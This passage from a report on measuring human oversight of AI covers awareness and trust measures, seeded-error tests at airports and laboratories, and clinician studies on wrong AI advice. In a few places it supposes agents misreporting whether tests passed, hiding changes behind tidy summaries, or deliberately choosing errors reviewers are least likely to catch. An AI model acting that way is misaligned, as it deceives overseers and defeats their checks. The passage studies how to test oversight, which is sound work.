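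Wang and colleagues had 18 people monitor simulated self-driving cars and drones. Participants rated their awareness lower for drones, because the demand on their attention was higher and their understanding lower, while their supply of attention didn't fall. They also rated it higher when they wore a vibrating vest with the screens switched off than when they watched the screens alone. The vest indicated where hazards were coming from, so it may have improved their actual awareness. But people with blank screens can't see a hazard that the vest fails to signal, and they wouldn't know to lower their rating. A supervisor who stops reading an agent's logs and relies on its tidy progress summary could overrate their awareness in the same way.

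### Trust, reliance and gaze

Jiun-Yin Jian, Ann Bisantz and Colin Drury published a widely used trust scale in 2000. They based it on words that people associated with trust and distrust, both between humans and towards machines. Respondents rate 12 statements about a system from 1 (not at all) to 7 (extremely). Five statements express distrust, for instance that the system is deceptive, and seven express trust, for instance that it is dependable. Researchers often reverse the distrust ratings and average all 12, although some report trust and distrust separately.

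It makes sense to ask people how much they trust an AI agent with particular kinds of action. A developer may rightly trust an agent to write code but not to report honestly whether the tests passed, and an overall rating would not show the difference. Asking again after the agent has made a visible mistake would show whether people adjust their trust in response to evidence.

Some questionnaires also include statements about the respondent. *Formulating Reinforcement Learning for Human-Robot Collaboration through Off-Policy Evaluation* (2026) used one, along with NASA-TLX, after people worked with different AI agents in a multitasking simulation. Some items asked whether the AI worked reliably, and others asked whether the person was generally inclined to trust AI. A fine-tuned agent got higher ratings on the positive statements. Higher trust is an improvement only if the agent deserves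 it, so a trust score is hard to interpret without the agent's actual error rate.

Reliance is what people do, as opposed to what they say they feel. One common measure, for tasks in which people answer before and after seeing the AI's answer, is the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final answer − first answer) ÷ (AI's answer − first answer)

If a teacher first gives an essay 50 marks, sees that the AI gave it 70 and settles on 60, the weight of advice is 0.5. For agents, researchers can count how often supervisors approve an action, open its details first, interrupt the agent, or give it standing permission to continue.

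These counts don't show whether the reliance was justified, and neither does the Durham officers' frequent agreement with HART. Suppose two supervisors each review 100 actions, ten of them harmful, and each approves 90. The first rejects the ten harmful actions. The second rejects nine harmless actions and one harmful one. Their approval rates are identical, but the first has a miss rate of zero and the second a miss rate of 90%.

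Eye tracking can help explain a mistaken approval because it records whether the supervisor looked at the relevant line and for how long. In the study by White and colleagues, some students said they skimmed the code or read the AI's explanation instead. An eye tracker could show whether a supervisor similarly reads an agent's summary but not its changes.

However, people can look at something without understanding it. *Measuring Situation Awareness* (2026), a review of 14 earlier reviews, found that eye tracking mainly captures perception. Of ten eye-tracking studies that also used SAGAT or a variant, only four found a significant correlation between the eye-tracking and SAGAT results.

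### Do the scores predict who catches errors?

*Measuring Situation Awareness* recommends SAGAT as current best practice for measuring awareness, partly because researchers have tested its validity more than that of other tools. Much of the support comes from a 2021 analysis by Endsley, SAGAT's inventor, in which SAGAT detected an expected difference in awareness in 85.5% of studies, compared with 64% for SPAM. Endsley also reported strong correlations between awareness and performance.

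Bakdash, Marusich and colleagues (2020), in *Statistical Significance Filtering Overestimates Effects and Impedes Falsification*, criticised an early version of this analysis that was published online ahead of print. Endsley had counted a paper as full support for a link with performance if at least one of its results was significant, and had averaged only the significant or nearly significant correlations. In a typical study of 24 people, a true correlation of 0.29 would reach significance 41% of the time, and with three such tests, the chance of at least one significant result is about 79%. When Bakdash and colleagues included all 241 reported correlations from 38 of the papers, the average fell from 0.46 to 0.29. They say the figures on detecting expected differences relied on the same at-least-one rule, so SAGAT's lead over SPAM is also uncertain.

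Bakdash (2021) followed this with a full meta-analysis of 678 correlations from 77 papers. The average correlation between awareness and performance was 0.26, and individual correlations could plausibly fall between −0.15 and 0.60. *Antecedents and outcome of situation awareness* (2026), a meta-analysis of 87 studies, also found a moderate positive association with task performance. At a correlation of 0.26, about 58% of the people in the top half for awareness would also be in the top half for performance, compared with 50% if the two were unrelated. That might be enough to compare two interfaces across many users but is far too weak to certify an individual supervisor.

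Performance in those studies covers many things besides catching errors. Durso and colleagues tested error detection directly with 12 air traffic control instructors. In two of five simulated scenarios, people playing the pilots or an assistant controller made planned mistakes, such as reading back an instruction incorrectly. The instructors noticed 50% of the mistakes when working alone and 54% with the assistant. The researchers measured awareness in the other three scenarios, using SAGAT, SPAM and SART in turn.

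None of the three measures predicted how many mistakes an instructor caught alone. In the team scenario, SART again had no predictive value, while correct SAGAT answers about the present situation explained 20% of the variation in mistakes caught. The time taken to pick up the phone in SPAM explained 33%. A slow pickup could be read as a sign of overload, but instructors who took longer had caught more mistakes. Durso and colleagues suggest that these instructors were reluctant to take their attention off the traffic.

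The study was small, with only four scored mistakes per scenario. Instructors who caught more mistakes alone didn't tend to catch more in the team scenario, so the detection scores may have been too noisy for anything to predict them. The results are weak evidence that awareness is irrelevant to detection, but they don't support using an awareness score instead of measuring detection.

Good awareness of the present may even reduce awareness of what comes next. Four instructors did well on SAGAT questions about the present but badly on those about the future. They left an average of 24 control actions unfinished at the end of the scenario, compared with eight for the two instructors with the opposite pattern. These groups are tiny, but the result is a good reason to report the levels of awareness separately. A supervisor absorbed in what an agent has just changed may not notice what it is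 likely to do next.

NASA-TLX scores were not a reliable guide to performance either. Instructors who reported low mental demand received better evaluations from an expert observer in one scenario and worse evaluations in another.

Scores can also change while accuracy stays the same. In White and colleagues' study, students' reaction times suggested that they worked harder with the chatbot, but they understood the code no better. Most scored near the maximum with or without it, so it might still help with harder programs. Confidence is no more reliable as a guide to accuracy. In one experiment on supervising agents, a new interface made people more confident but not more accurate.

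Long and colleagues gave 16 developers a dashboard for parallel agents. The developers completed coding tasks at a 63% higher rate, reported less effort to keep track of the agents and felt more aware of what was going on. But they didn't report significantly more control or more success in redirecting an agent. An organisation that measured only awareness and workload would have missed this and recorded a clear improvement in oversight. Long and colleagues suggest that developers need an easy way to get from the overview back to the code.

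### Using the scores to explain a miss

The instruments are more useful once someone knows an error got through. Suppose a supervisor approves a command that deletes the only backup of a database. The table lists some possible findings and what they would suggest.

| Finding | Likely explanation | Possible remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Eye tracking: the supervisor never looked at the command | Approving had become a habit, or the screen hid the command | Display the command before the approval button |
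| SAGAT: the supervisor knew about the deletion but not that it was the only backup | Comprehension failed | Show what else depends on the file |
| SPAM: the supervisor was slow to find which files the agent could delete | The information was hard to reach | Put permissions on the main screen |
| SART: the supervisor gave a low rating for understanding | They felt lost and may have known it | Training, or an easy way to pause and ask |
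| NASA-TLX and a secondary task: high time pressure and slow responses | Too many agents or requests at once | Fewer agents per person |
| Trust scale and reliance: high trust and few checks, despite earlier failures | The supervisor trusted the agent too much | Regular feedback on the agent's mistakes |

A supervisor could get good results on every row and still approve a harmful command. They might look at the command, know what the agent is doing, have plenty of time and trust the agent no more than it deserves, but lack the expertise to see that one line is wrong. An overloaded colleague might catch the same mistake because they had once made it. Measuring how many errors supervisors catch requires giving them work that contains known errors.

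## Seeded errors: testing reviewers during real work

A seeded error is a known error that someone plants in a stream of work to see whether the reviewer catches it. Dong and colleagues planted wrong AI scores among those their teaching experts rated, but the experts knew they were in a study. An employer can do the same during ordinary work, when reviewers are as busy or bored as usual. In *One year later*, Schwaninger and Wales trace the idea to the psychologist Donald Broadbent, who in 1964 discussed inserting artificial signals into the work of radar operators and industrial inspectors.

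### Designing the test

Suppose a hospital wants to know how often its radiologists catch the mistakes of an AI tool that reads head scans for bleeding. The testers start by listing the kinds of mistake that matter, such as overlooking a bleed or marking one that isn't there. They should report the detection rate for each kind separately, because the rates can differ widely. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues, 2026) seeded 357 errors into 30 scientific papers to test AI reviewers. In the astrophysics papers, one model caught 80% of the numerical errors but only 18% of the misrepresented citations. A tester could have given that model almost any overall score between those two figures by changing the proportion of each kind of error.

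Seeded errors should be about as hard to notice as real ones. Zubeldia and colleagues graded theirs as subtle, clear or blatant. A hospital could seed errors involving bleeds similar in size and position to those that later scans revealed. A second expert should confirm that each seeded error is an error and that a radiologist could recognise it from the scan.

Testers then decide how often to insert errors. Frequent tests give quick results but take up more of the reviewers' time and make errors seem more common than they are. Airports typically test on 1% to 4% of bags, and a forensic laboratory in Houston aims for 5% of its cases. The hospital also needs scans that an expert has confirmed the tool got right, or it can't calculate a false alarm rate.

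The hospital could hide a test in two main ways. It could change the tool's result on a real patient's scan, which looks natural but endangers the patient if nobody changes it back. Or it could put an old scan with a known bleed into the queue under an invented name. That can't lead to the wrong treatment, but the invented patient needs a convincing age, history and referral.

For each test, the hospital records whether the radiologist objected, what they did next, how long they took and whether they suspected a test. Its software must withdraw the seeded result automatically, whatever the radiologist decided, before anyone acts on it. The hospital should check that this withdrawal works before it plants the first error. If the scan belongs to a real patient, a radiologist has to review it again with the tool's true result. A dangerous command planted among an AI agent's requests needs a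 similar safeguard, such as a dummy system that cannot carry it out.

### Fictitious weapons on airport X-rays

Airports have run seeded tests on a very large scale. In 2000, the US Federal Aviation Administration was introducing a system to add images of guns and other weapons to X-rays of passengers' bags and record how security screeners responded, according to Route Fifty's *Is that a gun or just a security test?* (2000). Officials hoped the system would make screeners more diligent. Screeners almost never see a real bomb, so the fake images also give them practice and feedback. Many countries now require this technique, called threat image projection.

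*Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues) analysed 1.2 million of these tests, which 728 screeners at a European airport took during a four-year period. Each type of X-ray machine had a library of about 1,000 threat images, mostly of bombs, showing every item from four angles. The system added a threat image to 2.9% of bags. A screener who suspected a threat pressed a button, and the system immediately showed whether it had added an image. If it had, the screener checked the bag again without the image; otherwise, staff inspected the bag further.

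The airport also sent people through security with real prohibited items in their bags, without telling the screeners. Screeners caught 79% of these items in 1,184 covert tests, a lower rate than for projected images. Buser and colleagues therefore warn that a screener who catches 90% of projected images may not catch 90% of real threats.

The projection scores helped predict who would catch the real items. A screener who scored one standard deviation higher had about 1.5 times the odds of success, which would raise a 79% chance to about 85%. An earlier study that Buser and colleagues cite found a correlation of 0.31 between the two kinds of test in one dataset and none in another. The scores are therefore more useful for comparing screeners or following a trend than for estimating how many weapons get through.

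Unrealistic images may explain some of the gap. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) had 51 screeners rate 600 projected images from their own airport, where the average detection rate was 88%. After correcting for how they chose the images, they found 34% had a visible flaw or showed an implausible scene. Some weapons appeared to pass through other objects, and screeners described seeing a gun on top of a small purse, where no terrorist would hide it. The problem affected 65% of images with the weapon among loose items in a tray, but only 8% of those with the weapon in a bag.

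If screeners caught every unrealistic image, an overall rate of 88% would mean they caught only 82% of the realistic ones. An organisation can make the same calculation for its own tests. The result is a worst case for realistic errors, since reviewers probably miss some of the artificial-looking ones too.

Projection records can also show when in a shift screeners miss things. CASRA (2018), a Swiss centre for security research, describes a study in which detection under high workload began to fall after ten minutes at the X-ray screen, by 2% at first and then faster as the shift went on. Occasional covert tests would be unlikely to reveal this because they would produce too few results for each part of a shift.

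Such analysis requires complete data. GAO (2016), the audit office of the US Congress, asked the Transportation Security Administration (TSA) for projection results from 2009 to 2014. The TSA couldn't provide scores for every airport, so the auditors couldn't describe national trends. GAO recommended that airports submit complete results and now lists the recommendation as implemented.

Projection tests only one part of airport security. In 2015, an undercover team got explosives and weapons past US screeners in nearly all of its tests, according to Truthout's *Government Watchdog Questions Value of Post-9/11 Travel Security Measures*. After further covert tests that September, an Inspector General told the U.S. House of Representatives that the failures involved technology and procedures as well as human error. A projected weapon can't reveal a faulty body scanner or a careless bag search.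 Seeded errors in AI outputs have the same limit if the test ends when the reviewer objects, because it doesn't show whether the objection leads to anything.

### Laboratory samples with known contents

Clinical laboratories undergo a similar test, called proficiency testing. An outside organisation sends a laboratory samples whose contents the organisation knows, then checks the laboratory's results. Washington State Department of Health's *Medical Test Sites* guidance requires at least five samples each time. LabCE's *External Quality Assessment* explains that US rules require laboratories to test these samples alongside patients' samples, and as many times as they test patients' samples. The rules also forbid laboratories from sending the test samples to another laboratory.

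Laboratories miss some abnormalities in proficiency tests. *CAP/ACMG proficiency testing for biochemical genetics laboratories* summarises results from 2004 to 2014 on four diagnostic tests for inherited metabolic disorders. Sensitivity ranged from 88% to 93% for the chemical analysis and from 82% to 91% for the clinical interpretation. Laboratories did worse when the abnormality was subtle or the chemical pattern complex.

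In most programmes, the laboratory knows which samples are tests. Parsons, Reilly and colleagues (2001), in *Evaluation of Blood Lead Proficiency Testing*, measured how much this affects results by sending portions of the same blood samples to up to 42 certified laboratories, both openly as tests and disguised as patients' samples. The laboratories gave unacceptable results for 4.5% of the open samples and 17.7% of the disguised ones.

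In the first phase, 13 of 22 laboratories performed significantly differently on disguised and open samples, and seven would have failed on the disguised samples while passing on the open ones. Parsons and colleagues regard most of the differences as clinically insignificant. But an estimate of the rate of unacceptable patient results based on the open samples would have been off by a factor of almost four.

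*Assessment of laboratory quality in urine drug testing* (1988), an earlier trial with 50 laboratories, also found that laboratories missed more drugs when they didn't know they were being tested, though the organisers had serious practical difficulties keeping the test secret. Laboratories may do better on open tests because they take extra care. *A novel proficiency test to assess the animal diagnostic investigation process* explains that some laboratories analyse a test sample several times and report the average, but analyse a routine sample only once. It also mentions anecdotal reports of laboratories stopping other work and recalibrating their instruments for a test.

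Disguising test cases as real ones can take a lot of work. At the Houston Forensic Science Center, which analyses evidence mainly for the city's police, a separate quality division invents cases (Hundl, Neuman and colleagues, 2019, *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory*). For a drunk-driving case, staff buy blood with a known alcohol concentration, remove the vendor's label and put the tubes in a standard police kit. They make up a suspect, an address and a driving licence number, and submit the kit through the police property room.

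Analysts still recognised 51 of the 901 cases they completed between 2015 and 2018 as tests. The handwriting on some forms looked too neat to be a police officer's, so the quality staff began writing messily or with their non-dominant hand. One fingerprint examiner grew suspicious because a crowbar had prints where nobody would normally hold it. Of the 51 cases, 31 involved seized drugs, partly because the drugs bought for the tests didn't look like those sold on Houston's streets.

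The testers made mistakes too. They accidentally contaminated a cocaine sample with methamphetamine, and the analyst correctly reported both drugs although the answer key listed only cocaine. A programme that automatically marked unexpected answers as wrong would have recorded this as the analyst's error.

### How many tests are enough?

Hundl and colleagues report that analysts completed all 901 cases satisfactorily. A perfect record doesn't prove that the failure rate is zero, because analysts who fail occasionally can also get through a series of tests without failing. If a reviewer's true miss rate is m, the chance of catching all of n independent seeded errors is (1 − m)ⁿ. The highest miss rate that is still reasonably compatible with a perfect record is the one that makes this chance 5%:

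(1 − m)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives m ≈ 3/n

If a reviewer misses none of n seeded errors, the 95% upper bound on the miss rate is about 3/n. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. After 300 tests with no misses, the bound is 1%, and after 901 it is 0.33%. The approximation is poor for small numbers. For a laboratory that gets all five samples right in a round of proficiency testing, it gives an upper bound of 60% on the error rate, while the exact bound is 45%. Even the exact bound is so high that one round is weak evidence of the laboratory's accuracy.

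Even a few misses raise the bound considerably.

| Misses | Upper bound after 300 tests | Tests needed for a bound of 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | about 300 |
| 1 | 1.6% | about 475 |
| 2 | 2.1% | about 630 |
| 3 | 2.6% | about 775 |

A reviewer who misses one error in a thousand still has a 26% chance of missing at least one of 300 seeded errors. An organisation that wants to demonstrate a miss rate below 1% therefore needs a reviewer whose true rate is far below 1%, or it needs to plan more than 300 tests. It should fix the number of tests in advance, because testing until the record looks good would invalidate the bound.

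If the hospital seeds errors into 3% of scans, it needs 10,000 scans to get 300 tests. A radiologist who reads 50 scans a day would need 200 working days, and the hospital may have updated the AI tool by then. Pooling results from ten radiologists would cut this to 20 days, but the average could hide one who misses far more errors than the others.

The rule also assumes that the tests are independent. *Blind testing in firearms* (Neuman, Hundl and colleagues, 2022) reports 570 decisions about bullets and other firearms evidence in Houston, with no false matches and no false exclusions. Dividing 3 by 570 gives a bound of about 0.5%. However, the decisions came from only 51 cases, and an examiner who misjudges one worn bullet may make the same mistake in every comparison that involves it. If the decisions in each case were either all right or all wrong, the bound would be 3/51, or about 6%,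 so the right figure is somewhere between 0.5% and 6%.

The definition of a miss matters even more. Examiners answered "inconclusive" in about 40% of the comparisons, and the laboratory counted those answers as satisfactory. This was reasonable because the testers had deliberately included guns that leave poor marks and pairs of guns that leave similar ones. But examiners also answered "inconclusive" for 31% of the pairs that came from the same gun. If a person reviewing AI output answered "not sure", that would count as a success if it stopped the output and a miss if the output went ahead anyway.

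Comparing individual reviewers is a different problem from setting a bound. Buser and colleagues measured the reliability of the screeners' scores, meaning the share of the variation between scores that comes from real differences and not from luck. About 100 projected images per screener gave a reliability of 0.7, which they consider enough for a first indication or for comparing groups. They recommend at least 0.8 for decisions that affect someone's job, such as compulsory retraining. A standard formula predicts the reliability of a record k times as long:

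new reliability = k × old reliability ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × old reliability)

Doubling the number of tests from 100 to 200 would raise a reliability of 0.7 to 0.82. The formula fitted the airport's data well, but the number of tests needed to reach 0.7 rose from 93 in the first six months to 189 in the last six. By then, the average detection rate had risen towards the maximum, so the screeners' scores differed less.

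The rise could mean that screeners had become more skilled or more familiar with the images, and the data can't show which. Buser and colleagues suggest replacing the easiest images when the average detection rate approaches 90%. This makes it easier to tell screeners apart, but the new scores can't be compared with the old ones unless some images stay the same.

### Estimating the errors that nobody found

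Seeded errors can also help estimate how many genuine errors remain in a batch of work, a method called defect seeding. Suppose a hospital plants 50 errors in a batch of AI-written discharge letters. Reviewers find 30 of them, along with 12 genuine errors. They found 60% of the seeded errors, so if they also found 60% of the genuine ones, there were 20 genuine errors in total:

genuine errors ≈ genuine errors found × (seeded errors planted ÷ seeded errors found) = 12 × (50 ÷ 30) = 20

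An estimated eight genuine errors remain. This estimate is quite uncertain because it rests on only 50 seeded errors, and the true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from 46% to 72%. Those rates imply a total of 17 to 26 genuine errors, including the 12 already found. This range doesn't account for the role of chance in finding those 12.

The method assumes that seeded and genuine errors are equally hard to find, which can easily be wrong. If the genuine errors were subtler and reviewers found only 40% of them, there were 30 in total and 18 remain, more than twice the estimate of eight. Nothing in the results would show that the estimate was too low.

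A US government contest for AI systems that find security flaws illustrates this. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) reports that the finalists found 54 of the 63 flaws that the organisers had planted in open-source software, as well as 18 genuine, previously unknown flaws. Defect seeding would give an estimate of 21 genuine flaws in total, with only three still unfound. That is hard to believe, because the genuine flaws had already escaped the software's developers and users and were probably harder to find than the planted ones.

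Ghanem proposes measuring the discrepancy by dividing the reviewer's miss rate on the AI system's own errors by their miss rate on errors that someone else seeded. In the discharge letter example, a reviewer who misses 60% of the AI's own errors and 40% of the seeded ones has a ratio of 1.5. A ratio of 1 would mean that the reviewer finds the AI's own errors no harder to catch than seeded ones.

Calculating the ratio requires a set of genuine AI errors found independently of the reviewer. The hospital could have specialists recheck a random sample of letters against patients' records. Ghanem recommends calculating the ratio separately for each kind of flaw and recalculating it whenever the AI model changes. The proposal is theoretical so far and includes no new measurements of human reviewers.

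### Objections and side effects

The blood lead results support the objection that people behave differently when they suspect a test. Hiding the tests reduces the problem but doesn't remove it, because reviewers usually know that a testing programme exists. The European screeners knew that the airport was monitoring them through projected images. If this made them more careful with every bag, the measured rate would be accurate while the programme continued but would overstate their performance at an airport without one.

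Reviewers may also start looking for signs of a test instead of errors. In Houston, analysts who correctly identify a test case win a coffee-shop gift card, but they have to explain what gave it away, which helps the quality staff improve the disguise. Analysts who wrongly suspect a test pay a dollar. Hundl and colleagues acknowledge that the reward made analysts "hyperaware" of the programme. Asking reviewers about their suspicions only after they finish a case, and reporting results with and without the recognised tests, would at least show how much this affects the results.

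Seeding also makes errors more common, and people tend to catch a larger share of errors when there are more of them. If the AI tool is wrong on 1% of scans and the hospital adds errors to another 3%, radiologists will encounter four times as many errors as before. Airports seed errors partly for this reason, since screeners who see more weapons should be better at noticing a real one. But a hospital that runs the test for a month and then stops can't assume the detection rate will stay the same afterward. The hospital could vary the seeding rate at random between weeks, say from 0.5% to 3%, and see whether the detection rate falls when fewer errors are seeded. At 0.5%, it would need 60,000 scans to include 300 seeded errors.

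Immediate feedback can lead reviewers to dismiss real problems. Buser and colleagues warn that screeners who only ever see projected threats may wrongly assume that a bag is safe when told that the system didn't add an image. The message should worry them more, because whatever they noticed is really in the bag. Reviewers of AI outputs could similarly learn to treat an objection as a false alarm unless it turns out to be a test. Delaying the feedback until a colleague has investigated the objection would avoid this, and occasional tests that the system doesn't reveal would keep reviewers expecting real errors.

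The hardest objection to answer is that planted errors may not resemble those of a capable AI system. If a tester changes one number in a report, the rest of the text may contradict it. But an AI system that misreads a scan can write a description, an explanation and a recommendation that all agree with the misreading. Zubeldia and colleagues acknowledge that their error categories may not reflect naturally occurring errors in papers. Testers could make the errors more realistic by having the AI write the whole report from a false starting point.

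Replaying the AI's own past mistakes would be even better, but the hospital only has the ones that somebody noticed, and these are probably easier to spot than average. Including mistakes that were discovered because a patient later became ill would help to balance the set. Even then, the test wouldn't show how well a reviewer would catch an AI system that deliberately made the errors the reviewer was least likely to notice. To test for that, someone who knows the reviewer's weaknesses would have to choose the errors.

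Covert tests can also damage trust between reviewers and their employer, though the evidence is mostly anecdotal. Hundl and colleagues describe winning the support of staff, police and prosecutors as one of the biggest challenges of the Houston programme. They introduced the tests gradually, over several years, and note that the results give analysts data to support their testimony in court. It also helps if the employer announces the programme, keeps only the timing secret, and uses the results first to fix working conditions.

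Punishing people for a few misses would be unfair as well as unpopular. If a hospital retrained everyone who caught fewer than 16 of 20 seeded errors, a radiologist who catches 90% of errors in the long run would have a 4% chance of being retrained because of bad luck. Under EU rules, airport screeners whose projection scores fall below a set level must undergo extra training, and some airports also reward or penalise staff for their scores. When the stakes for individuals are higher, employers need more tests before acting, and reviewers have more reason to learn what a test looks like.

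Seeded tests can involve people who never agreed to take part. The Houston laboratory gets permission from police officers before using their names on invented requests and tells them each time it does, so they don't give the test away if an analyst calls with a question. It limits invented fingerprint cases to property and other nonviolent crimes, because examiners search prints from these crimes only in a local database, which keeps the fictitious suspects out of state and national records. A hospital would need similar precautions to keep an invented patient out of its billing and research data, and it would need a rule that suspends testing when the emergency department is full.

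## Experiments on clinicians shown wrong AI advice

A hospital that plants AI errors among its radiologists' cases learns how often they miss those errors, but not whether the AI advice caused the misses. A radiologist who overlooks a small bleed on a scan that the tool labelled normal might have overlooked it without the tool. A reader study can help to answer this question. Radiologists interpret the same images with and without AI advice, usually weeks apart so that they forget the images. The researchers already know the right answers and make sure that some of the advice is wrong. If radiologists find 90% of a set of tumours alone but only 60% when the AI has labelled the same images normal, the wrong advice has lowered their detection rate by 30 percentage points.

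Medical papers distinguish false negatives, such as an overlooked tumour, from false positives, such as a healthy patient sent for more tests. If someone overseeing an AI tool accepts either kind of mistake from it, that counts as a miss.

### Wrong categories for mammograms

*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with the help of a supposed AI system. The researchers had chosen its suggestions themselves. Each suggestion was a category on BI-RADS, a standard scale that radiologists use to describe breast findings and that helps doctors decide what to do next. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system. Twelve of the other 40 were wrong.

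The table shows how often the radiologists chose the correct category. The figures for mammography experience come from Diagnostic Imaging's *What a New Study Reveals About AI, Bias and Mammography Assessment*.

| Group | Average experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 inexperienced radiologists | 5 months | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| 11 moderately experienced | 13 months | 81.3% | 24.8% |
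| 5 very experienced | almost 11 years | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The novices did about as well as colleagues with a decade more practice when the AI's suggestions were correct. The groups differed only when the suggestions were wrong, so a hospital that checked its radiologists' work only on cases the AI got right could not tell which of them could work without it. The novices gave the AI's accuracy a median rating of nine out of ten and their own skill two out of ten. They were also the most likely to follow a suggested category that was too high.

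The 12 mammograms with wrong suggestions may have been harder than the others, which would explain part of the fall from 80% to 20%. The study can't rule this out because the radiologists never read the mammograms without AI. If the novices would have got half of those 12 right alone, the wrong advice lowered their accuracy by 30 points, not 60. Radiologists also got no credit for rejecting the AI's suggestion if they then chose another wrong category, so the figures combine detecting the AI's error with correcting it.

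### Mistakes that radiologists did not make alone

*Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists* (Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues, 2023) compared radiologists' decisions with and without AI advice. Six radiologists read the same 90 chest X-rays four times, at least a month apart, and decided whether each patient needed a follow-up CT scan. Half of the patients had lung cancer. The radiologists worked without AI in the first session. In the other three, a fake AI labelled every X-ray "Normal" or "Abnormal" and made the same 12 mistakes each time, labelling four cancers normal and eight healthy patients abnormal.

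The researchers said they were evaluating several AI programs. One radiologist doubted this story, so the analysis covers the other five. In one session, the radiologists believed that the AI's result would stay in the patient's file, and in another they believed it would be deleted. In the last session, the result stayed on file and a box outlined the suspicious area on any X-ray labelled abnormal.

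| Session | Cancers overlooked, of those the AI labelled normal | Healthy patients sent for CT, of those the AI labelled abnormal |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 2.7% | 51.4% |
| AI result kept on file | 33.0% | 86.0% |
| AI result deleted | 26.7% | 80.5% |
| AI result kept, with box | 20.7% | 80.5% |

Working alone, the radiologists found nearly all of the four cancers, so the wrong labels probably caused most of the later misses. But the radiologists had wanted to scan about half of the eight healthy patients before any AI was involved, so only about 35 of the 86 points are due to the advice. Correct labels made the radiologists more accurate than they were alone.

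The evidence for differences between the three AI sessions is much weaker. Five radiologists reading four cancers make only 20 readings per session, so the apparent benefit of the box amounts to two or three readings. The session with the box also always came last, when the radiologists had already seen the X-rays three times. The box could not mark a cancer that the AI had labelled normal. Bernstein and colleagues suggest that it left the radiologists with more attention for the unmarked X-rays, which is possible but untested.

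Deleting the AI's results slightly reduced unnecessary scans, but the apparent effect on overlooked cancers could be due to chance. Bernstein and colleagues think that radiologists are reluctant to disagree with an AI on the record. However, a hospital that deletes the AI's results can no longer check how its radiologists respond to wrong advice. It could instead keep the results in a separate log for quality checks.

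### Errors made by real AI products

In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms* (Kim, Schramm and colleagues, 2025), nine radiologists read 20 scans with and without a commercial AI product that marks possible aneurysms, which are bulges in the arteries of the brain. On ten of the scans, the product had marked something harmless, such as a loop in a blood vessel.

Three of the readers were trainees with a year or less of neuroradiology. Without AI, they were certain there was no aneurysm at the spots the AI had wrongly marked in 19 of 30 readings. With AI, they were certain in only seven, and the number of follow-up MRI scans they recommended rose from nine to 21. The three most experienced readers were certain in 19 of 30 readings both with and without AI.

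The same trainees found 69% of the real aneurysms alone and all of them with AI. Readers at every level were also faster with AI, and the average time per scan fell from 179 to 136 seconds. For trainees, the product prevented missed aneurysms but led to some unnecessary scans, a tradeoff most doctors would probably accept. But the researchers did not select scans on which the product had overlooked an aneurysm, and many of the readers assumed that it would overlook very few.

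In *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026) tested how well people read mammograms when a commercial AI misses a cancer. Ten readers from the NHS breast screening programme read 60 mammograms without the AI and, six weeks later, with it. The AI had failed to mark the cancer on 14 of the mammograms. The median reader found 71% of these cancers without the AI and 39% with it.

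Readers did better with the AI on another 14 mammograms, where it had marked healthy tissue. They correctly cleared 39% of these women with the AI, compared with 21% without it. This is the opposite of what happened to Bernstein's radiologists and Kim's trainees. One possible reason is that the product showed a suspicion score from 0 to 100 beside each mark. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes a normal mammogram on which the highest score was 35. Six of the ten readers raised a false alarm on it without the AI, but only two did with it, perhaps because the low score reassured them. Another possibility is that the readers became less willing to recall anyone, which would lead them to find fewer cancers as well as raise fewer false alarms.

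According to AuntMinnie, the researchers advise vendors to focus on avoiding missed cancers, since human readers may dismiss false marks. That seems reasonable for NHS readers with a median of 14 years' experience, but Kim's trainees did not reliably dismiss them.

The researchers also tracked the readers' eyes. On the cancers that the AI had failed to mark, the readers' gaze settled on 0.44 points per second with the AI and 0.47 without it. That difference seems too small to explain the fall of 32 percentage points alone. Some readers may have looked at the cancer but dismissed it because the AI hadn't marked it.

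### An AI that gets worse, and the value of judging first

A system can also deteriorate over time, and a reviewer then needs to notice the pattern as well as the individual errors. Schlicker and colleagues tested this in their heart-sound trial. The 48 physicians and students classified 40 recordings as normal or abnormal, in four blocks of ten. The researchers had edited the AI's advice by hand, and it was right on nine recordings in the first block, six in the second, five in the third and none in the fourth. In the last block, the picture of each heart sound also came from a different recording, as an extra clue.

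The participants' accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last, where always choosing the opposite of the AI's answer would have scored 100%. Afterwards, only six of the 48 mentioned that the AI had become less reliable. When the researchers asked directly about changes in the system, 18 said they had noticed a decline.

Half of the participants had to classify each recording before they saw the AI's answer, and could then change their minds. The others saw the AI's answer first. In the last block, those who judged first got 52% of their final answers right, compared with 65% for the others. Schlicker and colleagues had expected judging first to help, because people who already have an opinion can treat the advice as one more piece of evidence.

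The first group's initial answers were about as accurate at the end of the session as at the beginning. They had formed sound judgments and then abandoned some of them. Schlicker and colleagues suspect that these participants doubted themselves before they doubted the AI. They had read in the instructions that it was 96% accurate in validation, so someone who kept disagreeing with it had reason to think the fault was their own. Their confidence in their initial answers did fall sooner than their trust in the AI. But this explanation is tentative, and in the whole sample, confidence and trust fell by about the same amount, roughly a third of a point on five-point scales.

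Each group had only 24 people, and an AI would rarely fail completely while also showing mismatched pictures. Having clinicians judge before they see the advice may still help when an AI is wrong only occasionally. It also helps with measurement, because the initial answers show how often the advice turned a right answer into a wrong one. A hospital could collect these answers during ordinary work if it accepted the extra time.

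Reviewers who see one patient at a time cannot easily notice that a system is getting worse. Schlicker and colleagues suggest that hospitals and developers track the system's results across many patients to detect this.

### How the mix of cases changes the readers

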